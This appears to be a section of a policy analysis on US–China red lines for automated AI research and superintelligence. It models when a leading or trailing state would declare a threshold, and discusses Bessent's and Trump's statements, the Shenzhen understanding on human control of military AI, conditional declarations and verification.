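A state's willingness to pause helps explain which declaration it would choose. A state that would not pause even alongside its rival has no reason to promise to stop, though it may still issue a one-sided warning. A state that would pause only if its rival does too should prefer a conditional declaration. A state frightened enough to pause alone can make a symmetric declaration without waiting to see what its rival does. If both states are below the points at which they would pause, fear of being overtaken forces them into a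 race, which the paper calls "Preemption".

A trailing state gives up less by declaring, because its laboratories can't yet reach the line it promises not to cross. If it gives up only 2 points and the promise has a 10% chance of restraining a leading state, with b still at 100, the expected net gain is 8 points. But the loss grows as the trailing state catches up, and when its laboratories reach the line, it will face the same decision the leader did. The leading state can foresee this, so it will probably offer little in return for the promise.

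Being behind also helps in negotiations. The Los Angeles Times asks who would be responsible for stopping at the threshold of self-improving AI if only the Americans were trying to reach it. It also describes a pattern in earlier talks, including those over China's entry into the World Trade Organization, in which Beijing said it was behind and obtained easier terms. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, doubts that China is behind by choice. Leaders of China's top laboratories have complained publicly that they lack computing power.

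If a trailing state gives up so little by declaring a threshold, it is a little surprising that Beijing doesn't seem to have declared one. One possible reason is that Chinese officials don't expect the danger. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that they were not as "AGI-pilled" as Americans, meaning less convinced that human-level AI is close and will change everything. If so, they would see less benefit in stopping an American project. Another possible reason is that they expect to catch up. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China was close enough to believe it could, VOA reported. A state that expects to reach the threshold next year would soon give up as much by declaring it as the leader would.

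The leading state's main difficulty is that it has to stop first. If its laboratories reach the line four months before the rival's, they have to wait four months before the rival can either hold back or cross it. If the leading state loses 10 points for each month it waits, it will have lost 40 points, or 70 with a seven-month lead, by the time it learns whether its guess about r was right.

This is less risky than it sounds, because the rival spends those months catching up. The leading state loses its lead without falling behind, and it could resume if the rival crossed the threshold. A government that mainly wants to avoid defeat could tolerate that, but one that thinks its safety depends on being ahead would see it as a serious loss.

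A leading state can delay restricting its own companies by setting the threshold beyond their next model. No company has to stop this year, and the government gets some credit for having a limit. But the rival will reach the threshold even later, so the declaration doesn't restrain the rival this year either. By the time the threshold applies, the leading state's companies will have spent more money on approaching it, and a different government may have to tell them to stop.

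States have a better reason to declare a threshold early, while no company is near it. At that point no company has built its business on crossing the threshold, and no state can be sure of reaching it first. A government that thinks it is as likely to be behind as ahead has a good reason to accept a rule that applies to everyone. Once a state is clearly ahead, it has less reason to accept the rule because it knows it is the one that would have to stop.

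But an early red line has to describe something nobody has seen. Waiting would give governments a clearer idea of what to forbid, but forbidding it would then be harder. A former frontier-laboratory researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A fixed line can't allow for circumstances, but companies also can't negotiate exceptions to it. That rigidity is most useful if governments agree on the line before any company wants an exception.

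### What Washington and Beijing have said

American officials talk as if expected reciprocity (r) were close to zero. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages the relationship with China on AI, said in September 2026, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reported that he told an event on 8 September there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won. For a state that believes stopping means defeat and is certain its rival won't stop, silence about its own laboratories is the obvious choice.

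Taken literally, though, Bessent's reason for not pausing is that China won't. A government in a trust dilemma would say the same if it expected its rival to race, and his reason leaves open what the United States would do if China paused.

President Trump's objection goes further than Bessent's. After his September summit with President Xi, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he was also reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. China could remove Bessent's stated reason by pausing, but Trump would still want to stay ahead. In November he told Asia-Pacific leaders that his government opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", the administration's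 abbreviation for super intelligence. He also said in that speech that the technology had some bad elements and that "we have to be very careful" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

Bessent told a House committee that the administration was aiming for "the optimal growth rate", which took account of safety as well as innovation, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balancing AI innovation and safety in race with China*. He also said it mattered "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", which is a reason to limit a rival's companies but not one's own.

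These political speeches may be a poor guide to what the government would accept in private. The Straits Times thought Bessent's remarks of 8 September were partly meant for Americans who objected to data centres near their homes. The claim that China won't pause is a good argument to give voters for building a data centre, whatever the speaker thinks about r.

Sullivan's remark that Beijing sees American proposals for limits as a trap gives another reason why r might be low when the declarer is American. He was describing his experience up to January 2025, but China's public statements since then are fairly consistent with his remark. In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create new injustices. He was objecting to one country having too much of the technology, and a limit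 that kept the United States permanently ahead would not answer that objection, even if it applied to both countries.

Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a think tank, came closer to declaring a red line. "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance," he said, and he described Chinese control of rare earths as a way to prevent it. Gao doesn't speak for the government. He also gave this red line as the reason China was pushing for AI leadership. Because the line is set at an outcome, dominance, it doesn't restrict a trailing state's own AI development until that state is well ahead.

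The Chinese scholar Liu Chong prefers graded risk levels to an abstract red line. With levels, two governments that disagree about where the danger starts could still agree to report to each other when a company reached a modest level, and postpone the argument about stopping. The leading state would lose a different amount at each step, perhaps 2 points for a report and 40 for a halt, so it could begin with the steps that lose it least and see whether the rival did the same. The scale Anthropic used to measure how much of its research is led by AI could serve as a starting point for the levels.

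The disadvantage of graded levels is that governments might never take the most demanding steps. A state that had agreed only to more reports and safeguards as its companies moved up the scale would have no obligation to stop them at the top, and its rival would have little reason to fear reaching the top first. Graded levels also need at least one fixed point to deter anybody, and the two sides would have to argue about it just as they would about a red line.

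### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

So far the United States and China have mostly agreed on ways to talk. After the September summit, the White House announced the incident channel and a U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on "risks and benefits", which is to meet by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

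McGuire thought these results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic aim was to begin a conversation about how each country saw the risks. Such a conversation would be a modest step but a useful one, because if Chinese officials came to share more of the American concern about loss of control, they would have more reason of their own to hold back, and r would rise without any declaration.

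On 10 November Bessent said he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said on television that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

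The Chinese account was broader and less definite. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to the state news agency Xinhua, Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Chinese readout also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, though the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

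The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, goes further than the one Biden and Xi reached in Lima, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it doesn't limit what either country's laboratories may build. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. So k was about zero for the laboratories.

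Xi's phrase could become more awkward for his own government. A laboratory where AI systems design their successors unsupervised is hard to describe as keeping AI under human control. If a Chinese company were the first to run one, an American official could quote the phrase. The argument would be reasonable but legally weak, because Xi was proposing joint work and did not promise to stop anything.

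The leaders met in the same week that the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The governments reciprocated some restraint over military decisions, where it required little of them, while answering pressure with pressure over computing power, where neither wanted to give way. A limit on automated research would have to survive the kind of rivalry seen in the dispute over computing power.

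### Alternatives to a plain declaration

A government can be vague about the threshold or about what it will do when someone crosses it, but only vagueness about the threshold protects its own laboratories. If it says clearly that no state should automate AI research but is vague about the punishment, rivals can still quote that rule back at it. If it says that it will not accept "a reckless bid for superintelligence" without defining "reckless", it can always say that its own companies are being careful.

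*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the American government have a detailed, largely classified policy for officials and a shorter, deliberately less specific public statement. The government would make its red lines clear but keep some of its possible responses secret. This proposal is about deterring the theft or sabotage of American AI systems. A very clear red line there wouldn't restrict American laboratories, but an equally clear one on automated research would describe something they are trying to do.

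Vagueness about the line reduces both w and h. If it cuts the chance of restraining the rival from 15% to 8%, and the penalty for doing the same research at home from 30 points to 5, the warning is worth 8 − 5 = 3 points. That is slightly better than silence and much better than a clear warning that the declarer ignores, which may be why governments like vague warnings. The danger is that the rival crosses the line without knowing it, or decides that there isn't one. A vague declaration also does little to bind the declarer's laboratories, since almost nothing they do will clearly contradict it.

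A government can be as precise as it likes in a private warning, naming the data centre that worries it and saying what will happen if work there continues. Voters and allies don't hear the warning, so they can't complain of a double standard, and the rival's leaders can back down without humiliation. Governments sometimes combine public and private messages. In September 2022 American officials said publicly that Russia would face catastrophic consequences if it used nuclear weapons in Ukraine, and that they had spelled out the details to Moscow in private.

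However, the rival may take a private warning less seriously than a public one, because the government that gave it can drop it without embarrassment. Allies can't help enforce a threshold they don't know about. The rival can also publish the warning when it would do the most damage, perhaps on the day one of the declarer's own companies announces that it has crossed the threshold. A private warning on its own does almost nothing to restrain the declarer's laboratories, although private talks might be a good place for each government to agree to a halt in return for one by the other.

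A conditional declaration looks very attractive in the model. If the state stops only when its rival stops, it never bears k alone, so the declaration is worth r(b − k). With r at 20%, that is 0.2 × (100 − 40) = 12 points. The same pessimistic government expected to lose 20 points by declaring the line and keeping to it whatever its rival did.

Cheating makes this less attractive. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that the rival pretends to stop but carries on in secret. In that case the declarer would lose 40 points with no benefit, so the risk reduces the average gain from 12 points to 4. At a 30% chance of undetected cheating, the gain disappears. This is why verification matters to a state that doesn't trust its rival, and why the condition "for as long as our rivals do" is worth little without some way of checking it.

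Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspection that reveals enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to threaten a state's security. Katzke and Futerman draw on this argument but think superintelligence is a favourable case, since building it would need enormous data centres that outsiders could see and distinguish from ordinary commercial AI. This seems too hopeful for a threshold set at automated research. A company could run that research on the same computers as its commercial products, and an inspector who looked closely enough to tell the difference would learn a great deal about both. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make control harder.

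The condition also creates a problem when one state is ahead. A trailing state that has not reached the line meets the condition without doing anything, so the leading state would have to stop before its rival had faced the same choice. For both states to give something up, the condition would have to require something of the trailing state immediately, such as admitting inspectors or limiting its largest data centres. Reciprocating would then be harder for the trailing state, and r would probably fall.

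If its terms hold, a conditional declaration binds the declaring state's laboratories more firmly than ambiguity or a private warning. It is an unusual deterrent because the rival's main reason to stay below the threshold is that crossing it would release those laboratories from their own limit.

The Shenzhen understanding draws the line at conduct instead of capability. Both countries can build any system they like and promise only not to let it start a major military operation by itself. This saves nearly all of k, so governments can agree to it while their companies compete, but it gives them less protection. A rival with a very powerful system may break its promise once it has a strong reason to, and the system may be dangerous even if nobody uses it in a war. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has publicly explained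 how it would monitor compliance. They also still have to decide which operations count as major.

A threshold based on conduct can still be demanding. For example, a promise not to let AI systems design their successors would require the leading laboratories to give up a lot. The burden was light in Shenzhen because the conduct chosen was something neither state was in a hurry to do. As with the Lima statement, each side would learn little from the other's compliance about whether it would stop its laboratories.

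### Whether self-binding is the purpose or the problem

In the model, k is a loss, but a government that fears its own laboratories may welcome a reason to stop them. Katzke and Futerman give an example that can support either side of the argument. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build the technology instead, which it considers equally disastrous. A state that cares mainly about its survival will go ahead, because 10% is the smaller risk.

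On the same figures, the United States would be safer if it stopped, provided that a declaration and its inspections reduced the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. Stopping would then serve its own interests, even if it didn't trust China completely. A one-sided warning might also reduce the chance of a Chinese project, but the United States would still face the 10% risk from its own.

Patell and Guest give another reason for a state to bind itself. A foreign government that fears what the United States will do with advanced AI may develop its own recklessly to keep up. Visible American restraint could make it less afraid. The foreign government might only need to believe that the restraint would last long enough for the strategic situation to change, for example because it caught up or found some other advantage. Patell and Guest claim only that restraint deserves to be weighed against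 other options, not that it is the best one. For a government that accepts this argument, a declaration that exempts its own laboratories fails in its main purpose, because the rival fears those laboratories.

One argument against a state binding itself is that it cannot be sure what its rival will do. A government that promises to stop may find that its rival has used the time to catch up, and that the promise has become hard to break. It may also learn that it set the threshold in the wrong place. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times in May that there was almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race. If they are right, even a short pause might lose the race, and a leader should avoid saying anything that might later be used to demand one.

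This case is much weaker if the leading state's own project might escape control. The disagreement is therefore partly about r and partly about whether k is a cost at all. A government that thought the research dangerous enough could want to stop its own laboratories even if it thought China very unlikely to reciprocate.

In its statements, the Trump administration clearly treats self-binding as a disadvantage, but its conduct in 2026 was less consistent. In June it cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, and it asked OpenAI to delay a full release, so it was evidently willing to hold back American companies when a particular model worried it. An incident like the one at Hugging Face, but more damaging, could quickly change its view of k. It might then declare a limit that it already wanted to impose at home. The declaration would add little in the first few months, because the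 laboratories would have stopped anyway. It would matter more a year later, when people were less frightened and the companies were asking to start again.
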